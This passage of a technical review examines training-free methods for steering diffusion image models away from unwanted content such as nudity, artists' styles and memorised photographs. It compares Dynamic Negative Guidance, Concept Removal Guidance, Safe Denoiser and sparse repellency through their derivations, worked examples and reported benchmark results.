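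log u_{t−1} = log u_t − (‖x_{t−1} − m_c‖² − ‖x_{t−1} − m‖²) / (2 s_t²)

For a single pixel with u_t = 0.10, s_t = 0.1, m = 0.50 and m_c = 0.58, a draw at 0.60 has squared distances of 0.0004 from m_c and 0.01 from m, so log u rises by 0.0096/0.02 = 0.48. The posterior rises from 0.10 to 0.162 and the odds from 0.111 to 0.193, which strengthens the next correction. A draw at 0.42 would instead lower the posterior to 0.038 and the odds to 0.040. Each step uses u from the previous step because the new value depends on where the sampler lands.

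In an image, the squared distances add up over thousands of numbers, and the evidence becomes lopsided. A model trained only on cats denoises a truck very badly, whereas a model trained on both denoises either well, so a single step can lower u drastically but raise it only a little. To compensate, Koulischer and colleagues multiply the difference of distances by a "temperature" of about 0.2 and add a small offset that favours increases in u. With that temperature, the first update in the example would give 0.110 instead of 0.162.

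They also clamp u between a minimum and a maximum. The formula needs these limits because both curves are approximations, so the product can exceed 1. Starting from u = 0.7, the same evidence would give 1.13, and the odds would turn negative. Takagi and Sugiyama point out that the bias of this estimate has no known bound. The update also divides by the variance of the step, so it requires a sampler that adds fresh noise.

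The main experiments removed one class at a time from models of MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). A second model, trained only on the forbidden class, served as the unsafe denoiser, so the tests didn't rely on a vague text prompt. Koulischer and colleagues varied the strength of each method and recorded how often the forbidden class still appeared, how evenly the other classes appeared, and the FID. When few forbidden images remained, Dynamic Negative Guidance had better class balance and FID than both the fixed weight and Safe Latent Diffusion on all four classes tested in each dataset. When suppression was weaker and the forbidden class still made up about 3% of images, down from 10%, Safe Latent Diffusion could have a better FID. Koulischer and colleagues attribute this to its element-wise weights, which can remove a detail locally.

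Even the best method left distortions. With the digit 0 removed, the model produced too many 1s and 7s, which look least like a 0, and too few 2s and 5s. Too strong a correction produces this pattern, and the settings, with λ₀ around 5 and a temperature of 0.2 or 0.25, were far from the exact weight. The results therefore support a tuned version of the theorem's correction more than the theorem itself.

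The evidence is thinner for text prompts. Koulischer and colleagues wrote five prompts that tend to produce an object without naming it, such as a classic British breakfast, and gave each a related negative prompt ("egg, sausage") and an unrelated one ("the view of a skyline"). A good method should change the image when the negative prompt is related and leave it alone otherwise. They measured how similar the guided image was to the unguided one under each negative prompt, then subtracted the related score from the unrelated score. The average difference was 0.052 for Dynamic Negative Guidance and 0.007 for the fixed weight, which changed the images almost as much when the negative prompt was unrelated. But they tuned the settings for each prompt and did not use a detector to check whether the unwanted objects were gone.

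### The objection to "not c"

Choi and colleagues argue that the odds suit a closed list of classes, where everything other than "cat" belongs to one of nine known classes, but not open-ended text. "Not nudity" has no single coherent meaning that a model could learn as an alternative class, so in their view it is ambiguous how to normalise any posterior for a text concept.

This objection goes too far logically, because if p(c | x) is defined for every image, then so is 1 − p(c | x), and the theorem needs nothing more. The objection has more force in practice, because a text-to-image model contains no calibrated p(c | x). Someone has to choose the prior that starts the recursion, and the right value differs enormously between prompts. With a user's prompt, the exact rule also needs a prediction conditioned on both y and c, which Koulischer and colleagues replace with the prediction conditioned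 on c alone. Choi and colleagues got little benefit from that version and rebuilt the method with a sum of the separate scores, so their comparisons use the rebuilt method.

They also object that a small error in a posterior near 1 changes the odds a lot. A posterior of 0.99 means odds of 99, and an error of 0.005 turns that into 66 or 199, whereas the same error at 0.5 changes the odds by about 2%. In their tests on Stable Diffusion 1.4, the posterior at first stayed so low that the weight was negligible, and raising λ₀ didn't help. Raising the temperature to 1.5 made the method effective but often left harmless pictures saturated or blurred. Capping the weight reduced this damage, but the tighter cap also let more attacks through.

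### Concept Removal Guidance

Choi and colleagues replace the posterior with a score that has no upper limit of 1 to run into. They define the presence of a concept c, for images drawn with the user's prompt y, as the average of log p(c | x). By Bayes' rule,

log p(c | x) = log p(c) + log (p(x | c) / p(x))

They drop log p(c), which doesn't depend on the image. Adding and subtracting log p(x | y) inside the average leaves a difference of two KL divergences:

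CP = KL(p(· | y) ‖ p) − KL(p(· | y) ‖ p(· | c))

The score is high when the prompt leads far from the model's ordinary output and close to the unwanted concept. For a well-trained model, each divergence equals a weighted sum, over the noise levels, of the average squared gap between two noise predictions. One noise level therefore contributes a multiple of

‖ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t)‖² − ‖ε(x_t, y) − ε(x_t, c)‖²

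This is positive when the prompted prediction lies closer to the negative prompt's prediction than to the blank one. With Δ = ε(x_t, c) − ε(x_t), the difference expands to

2 ε(x_t, y) · Δ + b, where b = ‖ε(x_t)‖² − ‖ε(x_t, c)‖²

The squared length of the prompted prediction has cancelled, which leaves an expression linear in it. During sampling, the method adds up this quantity along the one trajectory at hand and calls the sum so far H. For the steps still to come it uses a single look-ahead term based on the current clean estimate:

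CP = H + (k/2) (2 ε · Δ + b)

The constant k sets the weight of the look-ahead. Choi and colleagues set k to 16 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1,024 for Stable Diffusion 3, which has a different noise schedule.

The correction then solves a small optimisation problem at each step: find the noise prediction closest to ε(x_t, y) for which CP is at most a threshold τ. Because CP is linear in the prediction, the allowed predictions fill one side of a flat boundary, and the closest allowed one lies straight across it in the direction of −Δ. If CP is already at or below τ, nothing changes. Otherwise

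ε̂ = ε(x_t, y) − ω Δ, with ω = (CP − τ) / (k ‖Δ‖²)

For example, with CP = 46, τ = 30, k = 16 and ‖Δ‖² = 4, the weight is 16/64 = 0.25, and the corrected prediction has a score of exactly 30. The weight grows in proportion to the excess over τ, whereas the odds grow without limit as the posterior nears 1. In practice the method multiplies ω by a further 1.8 for nudity, which in this example lowers the score to 17.2, further than is needed to meet the threshold.

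The derivation dropped the prior p(c), so the threshold τ has to account for it. Since log p(c | x) can't exceed 0, a true log ratio can't exceed −log p(c), and a value of 30 would require a concept rarer than one image in ten trillion. Nudity is far more common than that, so the score used with τ = 30 is not a calibrated probability. Choi and colleagues call it a surrogate signal, and it does rise with NudeNet's scores in a scatter plot of images from attack prompts and harmless prompts. They don't prove anything about the distribution of the finished samples. The projection aims to keep each step close to the prompted prediction rather than to sample the safe distribution.

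The threshold reduces unwanted changes to harmless images. On COCO captions, FID was measured against the unmodified model's images, so a lower score means less change. Concept Removal Guidance scores 52.05 with the threshold at 0 and 36.05 with it at 30, while the fixed negative prompt scores 51.74. The third network prediction raises the time per image from 3.20 to 4.80 seconds on the graphics card used for the tests, which is about as long as Dynamic Negative Guidance takes.

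### Removing a painter's style

Removing an artist's style is a harder test of selectivity than removing nudity, because other artists' styles have to be preserved. Choi and colleagues steered Stable Diffusion 1.4 away from Van Gogh's style on 100 prompts for paintings by Van Gogh, Picasso, Rembrandt, Warhol and Caravaggio. Thirty people then picked the most likely of the five artists for each image, without knowing which method had made it. SAFREE and TraSCE are two other methods that act during generation.

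| Method | Van Gogh recognised | Other four artists recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 83.7% | 80.3% |
| SAFREE | 41.8% | 81.4% |
| TraSCE | 43.4% | 81.5% |
| Fixed negative prompt | 37.6% | 81.6% |
| Dynamic Negative Guidance | 30.4% | 72.4% |
| Concept Removal Guidance | 25.9% | 82.0% |

With five options and no "none of these", random guessing would give 20%, so Concept Removal Guidance's 25.9% is close to chance. It does no measurable harm to the other artists, whereas Dynamic Negative Guidance loses about eight points on them. That loss is better evidence that the two methods differ than their 4.5-point gap on Van Gogh. If the prompts were spread evenly, each method made only about 20 images meant to look like a Van Gogh, so a gap of that size is about what would result if all the participants changed their answer on one image.

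Results from automatic judges were less consistent. GPT-4o recognised Van Gogh in 10% of the images from Concept Removal Guidance and 15% of those from Dynamic Negative Guidance, while Gemini 2.5 Flash recognised him in 15% and 5% respectively. For SAFREE's images, the rate was 25% with Gemini and 85% with another model, Qwen3-VL. GPT-4o's accuracy on the other artists fell from 90% to 78% under Concept Removal Guidance, a loss that the 30 human participants did not perceive. A second trial, on the contemporary illustrator Kelly McKernan, used only automatic judges. GPT-4o recognised McKernan's style in 80% of the unmodified model's images and 5% of those from Concept Removal Guidance.

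Choi and colleagues also tried to stop the larger model SDXL from generating the faces of Brad Pitt and Leonardo DiCaprio. GPT-4o-mini recognised Pitt in none of the resulting images and DiCaprio in 10%, but Qwen3-VL recognised each of them in a quarter.

### Changing the prompt's embedding or the attention

Some methods change the network's inputs or layers. In *Training-Free Safe Text Embedding Guidance for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, Na, Kang and colleagues (2025) rate the predicted clean image with a safety function and move the prompt's embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text, in the direction that raises the rating. They prove that, to first order, a small move of this kind is equivalent to adding a guidance term to the diffusion model's score. The method requires gradients through the denoising network, which raised memory use in their tests from 8 to 45 gigabytes,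 or to 23 at half precision.

Guo and Du address models distilled to produce an image in one to eight steps. Classifier-free guidance breaks down in these models, and trying to remove a lake can leave the lake in place and oversaturate the picture. Their method, Value Sign Flip, works in the attention layers, where each image patch gathers information from the words most relevant to it. It adds the negative prompt's words but reverses the sign of their contribution, so a patch that resembles the unwanted thing is pushed away from it more strongly, and the strength varies by patch, layer and step. On 200 deliberately awkward prompt pairs, such as a bicycle without wheels, it scored between 0.42 and 0.55 for leaving out the unwanted part, against 0.32 to 0.38 for earlier few-step methods.

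### Someone has to name the concept

All these methods depend on someone describing the unwanted content. Even the safety function of Na and colleagues compares the image with a written description for violence and uses the artist's name for style. For nudity, it replaces the words with NudeNet, a detector that someone had to train.

The wording of a negative prompt affects how well it works. Choi and colleagues collected 26 candidate terms for nudity from earlier methods and ranked them by their own presence score on images from two collections of attack prompts. "Sexual intercourse" scored high on one collection and "erotic art" on the other. Both collections also appear in their evaluation, which gave the seven terms they chose an advantage there. When they instead used eight terms from the chatbot Grok, the attack success rate on one of the collections, MMA-Diffusion, rose from 16% to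 27%.

A word in a negative prompt is useful only if the model has learned what it refers to. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advise against removing all inappropriate images from the training data, since a model trained without any could not be steered away from them. Their own results complicate that advice, because guidance and filtering together worked better than either alone on Stable Diffusion 2.0, whose developers had filtered sexual content out of the training images.

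The model's representation of a concept also carries associations from its training data. Given the prompt "Japanese body", Stable Diffusion 1.4 produced nudity in over 75% of images, compared with an average of 35% across 50 countries. The strong setting of Safe Latent Diffusion reduced these figures to 12% and about 9%, but countries with higher rates before still tended to have higher rates afterwards. Whoever writes the list of concepts to suppress also decides what users can't make. Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that similar techniques could be used for censorship, and urge anyone who deploys theirs to state openly which content it suppresses.

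No such list helps with a memorised photograph that has no name, or with an imitation that nobody foresaw, as in the Munch case.

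## Estimating the correction from a set of unsafe examples

Example files can replace the description that such cases lack. Safe Denoiser, a training-free method by Kim and colleagues, estimates both the unsafe denoiser and the unsafe odds from a reference set. Its estimate of the denoiser follows the definition closely, but its estimate of the odds keeps only one of the ratio's two terms, which causes several of the method's weaknesses.

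### The Safe Denoiser algorithm

Let x⁽¹⁾, …, x⁽ᴺ⁾ be the reference images. A sum over these files replaces the integral over all unsafe images:

Ê_unsafe = Σ_n w_n x⁽ⁿ⁾, with w_n = q_t(x_t | x⁽ⁿ⁾) / Σ_m q_t(x_t | x⁽ᵐ⁾)

w_n is the probability that file n produced x_t, assuming that one of the files did and that all were equally likely beforehand. The weights add up to 1, so the estimate is always a weighted average of the files.

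The exact odds are Z_unsafe p_unsafe,t(x_t) divided by Z_safe p_safe,t(x_t). The average kernel value

β(x_t) = (1/N) Σ_n q_t(x_t | x⁽ⁿ⁾)

estimates p_unsafe,t without bias if the references are a random sample of the unsafe data. Everything else in the ratio depends on the safe data, which are too many to sum over, so Kim and colleagues put a constant η in its place and obtain

Ê_safe = E_data + η β(x_t) (E_data − Ê_unsafe)

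At each step, the sampler computes the ordinary clean estimate and compares the current sample with every reference to get the weights and β. It sets β to zero if the noise level is outside a chosen guidance window. In text-to-image models, it also sets β to zero if β is below a threshold, because the sample already looks safe. It then forms the corrected estimate, adds any prompt guidance and passes the result to the solver.

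To see how the blend behaves, suppose there are three references at 1, 2 and 4, α_t = 1, and the noisy sample is at 2.4.

| Noise level σ_t | Weight of 1 | Weight of 2 | Weight of 4 | Estimated unsafe denoiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.329 | 0.348 | 0.323 | 2.32 |
| 1 | 0.238 | 0.586 | 0.176 | 2.11 |
| 0.25 | below 0.000001 | above 0.999999 | below 0.000001 | 2.00 |

At high noise, the estimate is close to the plain average of the three files, 2.33, and at low noise it is the nearest file.

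With images the collapse comes much earlier, because squared distances add up over every number in the latent, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16,384 of them. Suppose two references differ by 1 in each number, and a noisy sample comes from one of them with noise ten times as strong as the signal. The log of their weight ratio is then about 16,384/200, or 82, so the reference it came from gets practically all the weight.

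The experiments use a different kernel from the one in the theorem. Kim and colleagues replace q_t with a bell curve of fixed width s,

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / (2s²))

*Safety-Guided Flow* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2026), a follow-up that shares two authors with the original paper, reports that the method as implemented also compares the references with the clean estimate instead of the noisy sample, which keeps the distances stable. The weights then no longer sharpen automatically as the noise falls. They also no longer follow from Bayes' rule, because they aren't the probabilities that a given reference produced x_t, and the width becomes another parameter to tune.

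### Where the estimate departs from the exact correction

Using a finite set of unsafe examples causes two errors. An unsafe image that resembles none of the examples is barely corrected, because every kernel value is small. When a single example dominates the blend, the direction E_data − Ê_unsafe contains every difference between the current image and that example, including the background and lighting. Kim and colleagues observed that corrections late in sampling damaged the images, which they attribute to the blend of examples acting as structural noise while the model is working on details.

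The files may also be an unrepresentative sample. Stable Diffusion 1.4 itself generated the 515 nudity references from the user prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected. The images it generates for an attacker may be different.

The missing denominator matters even when coverage is perfect. Take the earlier example in which −1 is safe and makes up 90% of the data, +1 is unsafe and makes up 10%, and the noisy sample is at 0.5. One reference at +1 covers all the unsafe data, so Ê_unsafe is exact and only the weight can be wrong. The value of η that would make the weight exact is 0.74 at σ_t = 2, 0.86 at 1, 12.5 at 0.5 and about 4.6 million at 0.25. A constant η = 0.8 gives:

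| Noise level σ_t | Exact weight | Estimated weight | Exact correction | Estimated correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.143 | 0.155 | −0.250 | −0.271 |
| 1 | 0.302 | 0.282 | −0.464 | −0.433 |
| 0.5 | 6.07 | 0.387 | −1.717 | −0.110 |
| 0.25 | about 987,000 | 0.173 | −2.000 | −0.00000035 |

The estimate is good at high noise but useless once the sample has settled on the unsafe value. By then the data denoiser and the unsafe denoiser give nearly the same output, and only a weight without an upper limit could turn their tiny difference into a useful correction. With the fixed-width kernel, the weight cannot exceed η, so the correction is zero when the clean estimate coincides with an isolated reference, and the method has to divert the sample before it becomes a copy.

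Dropping the denominator can also make the push too strong. A photograph of a swimmer might lie close to a nude reference in pose and colour. If ordinary beach pictures are far more common in that region, the exact odds are low, but the average kernel value doesn't take the beach pictures into account.

The tuned constant η has to compensate for all of this, and its value varies a great deal. Kim and colleagues used η = 0.33 and a kernel width of 3.15 with SAFREE, a method that detects unsafe words in a prompt and moves their embeddings away from the unwanted concept. With Safe Latent Diffusion they used η = 0.03 and a width of 1.0, and for a memorised photograph they used η = 0.69 and a width of 13.15. They list the need for tuning as a limitation. Someone with a new reference set would have to search for both values, using measures of safety and quality.

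The threshold also departs from the exact formula, in which the weight is never zero. It leaves most harmless pictures unchanged, but it also discards weak corrections, which can add up over many steps. The best threshold depends on how β is scaled, and therefore on the kernel width and the reference set.

### More references, a middling threshold and the running time

Kim and colleagues varied the number of nudity references between 200 and 500, with SAFREE also switched on. The attack success rate fell as the number rose, as it should if more references give better coverage. The range is too narrow to show where the gain levels off, or how few references would be enough for a more uniform target than nudity.

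Attack success was lowest at an intermediate threshold. With a threshold of zero, the sampler corrects every image within the guidance window, and with an infinite threshold it corrects none. If the weight were exact, there would be no need to exempt any samples, because safe-looking ones would get a suitably small correction. The best threshold being above zero therefore suggests that the estimated correction moves some samples in the wrong direction.

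The correction adds little computation, because it requires no extra runs of the network and a graphics card can compare a sample with hundreds of references at once. With 515 references, the time per image for Stable Diffusion 1.4 rose from 3.18 to 3.20 seconds. SAFREE alone took 4.22 seconds, which rose to 4.24 with 515 references and 4.29 with 3,000. Computing resources still limited the size of the set. For a test on seven kinds of inappropriate content, Kim and colleagues could use only 3,000 of their 4,703 candidate images.

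### Sparse repellency: a push inside a fixed radius

An earlier method avoids the odds altogether. Kirchhof, Thornton and colleagues (2024), in *Shielded Diffusion*, surround each reference z_k with a ball of radius r, which they call a shield, and intervene only when the clean estimate x̂ falls inside one. They call the method sparse repellency, or SPELL. It is the method that Liao and colleagues later used as a comparison in their memorisation test. The correction is

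Δ = Σ_k max(0, r/‖x̂ − z_k‖ − 1) (x̂ − z_k)

Each term is zero when the estimate is outside its shield. When the estimate is inside, the term moves it directly away from the reference by r − ‖x̂ − z_k‖, just enough to reach the shield's surface. With references at 1, 2 and 4 and a radius of 0.4, an estimate of 2.1 becomes 2.4, and an estimate of 3 does not change. The push is strongest near the shield's centre, where the bounded weight of Safe Denoiser has almost no effect.

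Kirchhof and colleagues prove that the finished image lies outside every shield if no two shields overlap. After the correction, the clean estimate is outside every shield at every step, and when the noise reaches zero, the sample equals its clean estimate. The proof fails when shields overlap. With a radius of 1 in the same example, an estimate of 1.5 lies inside the shields around 1 and 2, which push it by +0.5 and −0.5, so it doesn't move. Kirchhof and colleagues report no such problem in practice, and suggest merging overlapping shields or searching for a direction that leads out of all of them, which takes more computation.

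The guarantee covers only distance, which Kirchhof and colleagues measure in the model's latent space, where pictures with similar colours and composition lie close together. A protected face in a new pose, against a new background, could well be outside its shield. The method also does not aim for the safe distribution, because it moves an estimate to the nearest point outside the shield regardless of how common the images there are.

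Kirchhof and colleagues also tried a softer version. They started from the probability that the finished image lies outside every shield, which is one minus the unsafe posterior, and approximated the possible clean images by a bell curve around x̂. This again gave a push away from each reference, with a weight that fades smoothly with distance. They struggled to set the strength of the push because it depends on the overall probability of the shielded regions, which is unknown. Safe Denoiser uses η in place of this unknown probability. The soft weight also never reaches exactly zero, so every reference would affect every sample.

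With a hard edge, the sampler needs only the few references near x̂, which makes very large reference sets feasible. Kirchhof and colleagues shielded all 1.2 million training images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, while generating 50,000 images with EDMv2, a model trained on ImageNet. They used an approximate search to find the nearby references, and the computation this took depended on how many regions of the collection they searched.

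| Set-up | Images inside a shield | Precision | Recall | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDMv2 | 7.60% | 0.792 | 0.242 | 2.43 |
| With repellency, 1 region searched | 1.08% | 0.792 | 0.181 | 4.63 |
| With repellency, 3 regions searched | 0.33% | 0.777 | 0.162 | 7.79 |
| With repellency, 10 regions searched | 0.16% | 0.768 | 0.160 | 13.54 |

Precision here measures how realistic the images are, and recall measures how much of the variety in real images they cover. The number of near-copies fell from about 3,800 to about 80, but the running time rose to more than five times what it was. Recall dropped by a third. Kirchhof and colleagues expected a drop, because the comparison photographs can lie within the shields of similar training photographs. Some of the loss therefore follows from the goal, but the test can't show how much.

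The radius needs tuning, as η does. Kirchhof and colleagues used values between 20 and 200 for different models, after testing 16 candidates scaled to the typical distance between two generated images. They chose these values for a different use of the method, in which the shields surround a model's own earlier outputs so that repeated runs of one prompt give different images. Variety increased with every model they tried. Image quality hardly changed with most of them, but with Stable Diffusion 3 the FID on a set of captions worsened from 20.1 to 35.2.

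### Removing a class, a style and a photograph

Kim and colleagues compared Safe Denoiser with sparse repellency on models that take no text. One was an ImageNet model that uses a classifier to steer sampling towards a requested class. They used photographs of Chihuahuas from ImageNet's validation set as references and generated 50 images for each of the 1,000 classes.

| Method | Chihuahuas recognised | Other 999 classes recognised | Precision | Recall |
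|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 68% | 76% | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Sparse repellency | 0% | 1% | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Safe Denoiser | 0% | 14% | 0.62 | 0.58 |

Both methods removed the Chihuahuas completely. When asked for one, the model with Safe Denoiser drew other small dogs. But both methods also ruined most of the other classes, which the paper reports only in an appendix. Although the aim was to remove one class in a thousand, the classifier recognised the requested class in only 14% of the other images with Safe Denoiser and 1% with the other method. Kim and colleagues stress that Safe Denoiser did better, and they show trucks and churches that survived. The threshold is meant to spare samples far from the references, so it might have prevented some of this damage, but the algorithm uses it only for text-to-image models.

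The test is also a poor guide to how well sparse repellency works. Kim and colleagues set its radius to 300, which they describe as large, and multiplied its push by 0.01. Kirchhof and colleagues used the full push, or 1.6 times that with some models, and a radius small enough that most samples soon needed no push.

The second comparison tested whether each method could stop an unconditional face model, trained on the FFHQ dataset, from generating women. The references were 1,000 portraits of women from the CelebA-HQ dataset. A classifier labelled 64.0% of the unmodified model's faces as female, compared with 55.6% for Safe Denoiser and 53.1% for sparse repellency. With 1,000 images per method, the 2.5-point gap between the two methods could easily be due to chance. Image quality differed more clearly. The FID, measured against photographs of men, was 109.07 for the unmodified model, 96.57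 for Safe Denoiser and 130.52 for sparse repellency, which often produced faces with visible artefacts.

Kim and colleagues present the result partly as a way to reduce the model's bias towards female faces, and a shift towards equal numbers does help with that. But the result fails as a test of the theorem, because a safe denoiser would have produced no women, and the estimate removed about an eighth of them. The unwanted class makes up more than half of the data and overlaps with the rest in almost everything except the target attribute, so distance to a thousand portraits is a weak signal of which class a face belongs to.

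The demonstrations on copyright and privacy are only qualitative. In the Munch case, Safe Denoiser removed the style of *The Scream* and kept Barbie. Adding SAFREE gave both modern and classical pictures without the style. Kim and colleagues show a handful of images, with no counts over many prompts, no blind human judgements, and no checks on other painters' styles. Choi and colleagues made such checks for negative prompts.

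The paper's memorisation test uses a prompt that makes Stable Diffusion 1.4 reproduce a portrait of a real person almost exactly, with ten pictures collected from the internet as references. The corrected image is no longer a copy, but it keeps features such as the hair colour and clothing. This protects the person only if an acquaintance would no longer recognise them, which the paper doesn't measure.

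### A potential that covers both methods

Kim, Kim and Park derive both kinds of push from a single function, which assigns a number to every clean estimate according to how far it is from the references. The sampler moves the estimate in the direction in which the number grows fastest. Their function is a maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two probability distributions. To compute it, one takes a class of smooth functions and finds the one whose average differs most between the distributions. The size of that difference is the discrepancy. If a kernel k defines the class, no search is necessary, because the squared discrepancy is

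MMD² = E[k(a, a′)] + E[k(b, b′)] − 2 E[k(a, b)]

where a and a′ are independent draws from one distribution and b and b′ from the other. The first two terms measure how tightly each distribution clusters, and the third how close they are to each other. With a bell-curve kernel, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical.

In the safety method, one distribution is the single point x̂ and the other is the reference set:

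M(x̂) = 1 + (1/N²) Σ_i Σ_j k(x⁽ⁱ⁾, x⁽ʲ⁾) − (2/N) Σ_n k(x̂, x⁽ⁿ⁾)

Only the last term changes when x̂ moves. Writing K(x̂) for the average kernel value and w_n for the share of reference n in it, the gradient is

∇M = (2/s²) K(x̂) (x̂ − Σ_n w_n x⁽ⁿ⁾)

The bracket is the ordinary clean estimate minus a blend of the references, and K(x̂) is the weight. In its experiments, Safe Denoiser adds η K(x̂) times the same bracket, so its correction equals ∇M multiplied by η s²/2. The window and the threshold determine only when the correction applies.

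This equivalence holds for the method with a fixed-width kernel, but not for the exact identity. M depends only on the references, not on how common safe images are near x̂, so following its gradient moves samples away from the references but doesn't guarantee that they will match the safe distribution.

The match with sparse repellency is looser. A single reference at distance d contributes a push of size

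λ (2d/s²) exp(−d² / (2s²))

where λ is the strength, while sparse repellency pushes by r − d inside the shield and not at all outside. Kim, Kim and Park pick one distance d₀ inside the shield and choose s so that the two pushes are equal there. A suitable width exists only if (r − d₀) d₀ / (4λ) is at most 1/e. For a radius of 60, the one in the ImageNet test, and d₀ = 30, this means that λ must be at least 612.

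Sparse repellency and the potential can differ greatly away from the chosen distance. With r = 1, λ = 1 and d₀ = 0.5, the potential's width is 1.37 and both methods push by 0.5 at distance 0.5. At distance 0.1, sparse repellency pushes by 0.9 and the potential by 0.11. At distance 1, sparse repellency no longer pushes, while the potential pushes by 0.82. Kim, Kim and Park recover the hard edge by setting the gradient to zero outside the radius. The shared formula thus gives the direction of the push from each reference, but not how its strength varies with distance.

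The two methods can still give similar results. Kim, Kim and Park tested both on 500 ImageNet classes with Stable Diffusion 3, applying the pushes throughout sampling. At full strength, their own implementation of sparse repellency had an FID of 51.76 and the potential had an FID of 36.81, compared with 29.77 for the unmodified model. With the strength of both set to 0.03, the FIDs were 38.23 and 37.26, and the measures of variety and realism were also close. Much of the difference at full strength may therefore come from how hard each method pushes, since the same setting doesn't produce the same force in the two formulas.

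Safety-Guided Flow, the method built on the potential, also changes the kernel width, resetting it at each step so that the kernel equals 0.05 at the average squared distance to a few of the nearest references. A fixed width can be so narrow that no reference has any influence, or so wide that all have the same influence. Resetting the width avoids both problems but requires sorting the distances at each step. When used with SAFREE, Safety-Guided Flow adds 0.10 seconds per image with 515 references and 0.48 seconds with 3,200, compared with 0.02 and 0.07 seconds for Safe Denoiser. With SAFREE and the same 515 references, it let fewer nudity attacks through than Safe Denoiser on all three prompt sets.

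It also provides a quantitative test of memorisation. Kim, Kim and Park took a copy of Stable Diffusion 2.1 that had memorised Imagenette, a ten-class part of ImageNet, through fine-tuning, and used its training images as references. They measured the similarity between generated and training images and reported the 95th percentile, which only the most similar 5% exceed. Applying pushes throughout sampling lowered this value from 0.437 to 0.317, while FID rose slightly, from 41.19 to 43.07. This is better evidence than one changed portrait, but researchers had made the model memorise the images, and the defender held every file that could leak. Someone who wants to protect a few photographs in a model trained on billions would have references only for those photographs.

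### Moving away from bad examples is not enough to reach good ones

Avoiding a set of examples works as a safety measure because almost anything outside the set is acceptable, but it fails when only a few outcomes are good. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lookahead Sample Reward Guidance for Test-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models*, using a reward model that scores how well an image fits its prompt and people's taste. For each prompt, they generated 50 rough images in five steps each, scored them, and gave the low-scoring ones to Safe Denoiser and sparse repellency as references to avoid.

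Neither method raised the reward effectively. Kim, Shin and colleagues point out that Safe Denoiser acts only when the sample is close to pure noise. That suits safety, where wanted and unwanted images differ in broad outline, but a prompt can also specify colours and positions, which need finer control. If a prompt asks for a yellow bird and a black motorcycle, moving away from a picture of a black bird could just as easily lead to a red bird as a yellow one.

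Their own method, LiDAR, uses the good images too. It adds to the score

Σ_n (v_n − w_n) x⁽ⁿ⁾ / σ_t²

Here the x⁽ⁿ⁾ are all 50 rough images, and the w_n are the same noising-kernel weights as in the Safe Denoiser formula. The v_n come from multiplying each kernel value by exp(λ r_n), where r_n is the reward of image n, and then rescaling. This moves the sample toward images with a high reward and away from those with a low reward. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average reward rose from −0.001 to 0.384, and the time to generate four images rose from 7.07 to 13.41 seconds.

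A set of purely unsafe files doesn't show how often the model produces unsafe images for a given prompt, but a batch of rough images does. Suppose the reward only marked images as safe or unsafe, and λ were very large. The v_n would then vanish for unsafe images, and the sum would be the average of the safe images minus the average of all of them. This is an estimate of E_safe − E_data, the whole of the exact correction. No constant would have to replace the odds, because the proportions of safe and unsafe images in the batch would reflect them. However, the batch must contain safe images, and for an attack prompt with 96.2% unsafe outputs, 50 rough images would include about two.

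## When in sampling to apply the correction

The exact correction needs no schedule, because its weight starts at the prior odds and rises only for samples heading towards unsafe data. Practical methods instead apply the correction only within a guidance window, a range of noise levels that their designers choose, and the choices seem to conflict. Safe Denoiser corrects images only between t = 1.0 (pure noise) and t = 0.78, because its blend of reference images spoils detail later in sampling. Earlier research on negative prompts recommended waiting until the picture had begun to form, because an early negative prompt could introduce the object it named.

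### How the exact correction fades

The exact rule applies at every noise level, but its average correction shrinks as the noise falls. In the two-value example, where −1 is safe, +1 is unsafe and 10% of the data is unsafe, the average correction for a correctly steered sample is 0.20 in pure noise, 0.18 at σ_t = 2, 0.12 at σ_t = 1 and 0.02 at σ_t = 0.5. The average weight stays the same, but a few samples close to the unsafe value account for more and more of it. The others are already on the safe side and need little correction. In general, the average unsafe posterior among correctly steered samples never rises as the noise falls, because less noise means more evidence about which group a sample belongs to.

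How early this happens depends on how much the safe and unsafe images differ. *Critical windows* (2024) gives a theory of the narrow intervals in which a diffusion model settles particular features of an image. *Blink of an eye* (2025) shows that for two bell-curve clusters, the width of this interval doesn't depend on the dimension. To see why, suppose in a simpler case that a sample comes from one of two equally likely images, each at distance D from their midpoint, and α_t = 1. The log odds in favour of the true image then average 2D²/σ_t², with a standard deviation of 2D/σ_t, so the number of pixels matters only through D. At σ_t = 4D the log odds are 0.125 ± 0.5, which is very weak evidence, and at σ_t = D/4 they are 32 ± 8, which is near certainty.

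Early steps therefore settle differences that affect most of the picture, and late steps settle small ones. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) found a similar order when it applied ordinary prompt guidance in one noise range at a time. Guidance at high noise changed the layout most, at middle noise it changed the subject matter while keeping more of the original structure, and at low noise it changed mainly local details. A correction window that works for nudity could thus be too early for a small logo.

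### Why negative prompts seemed to need a later start

Ban, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Negative Prompts*, studied when negative prompts take effect in Stable Diffusion 2 with 30 sampling steps. They used the network's attention maps, which show where in the picture each word has an effect. The word "glasses" acted on a woman's face within the first four steps when it was in the user's prompt, but not until the eighth when it was in the negative prompt. The network processes the two prompts separately, so the negative prompt can't affect the face until the user's prompt has produced it. Over ten pairs of prompts, the influence of negative nouns peaked at about step 5, and that of negative adjectives levelled off at about step 10.

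A negative prompt applied early can also produce the object it was meant to remove. In one example, the model drew no glasses without a negative prompt, but did draw them when "glasses" was the negative prompt for the first three steps only. Ban and colleagues call this reverse activation. Their explanation is that subtracting the pattern of an object from a plain background leaves an outline of that object, which the model's ordinary prediction then starts to fill in. The negative prompt cancels this tendency while it stays on, but if it stops after a few steps, the tendency persists because the noise predictions at neighbouring steps are almost parallel.

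The failure therefore involves a fixed push away from an object that was not going to appear, when the exact weight would be close to zero. Safe Denoiser also starts its correction immediately and stops it early, so it could in principle have the same problem, although its threshold exempts samples that are far from every reference.

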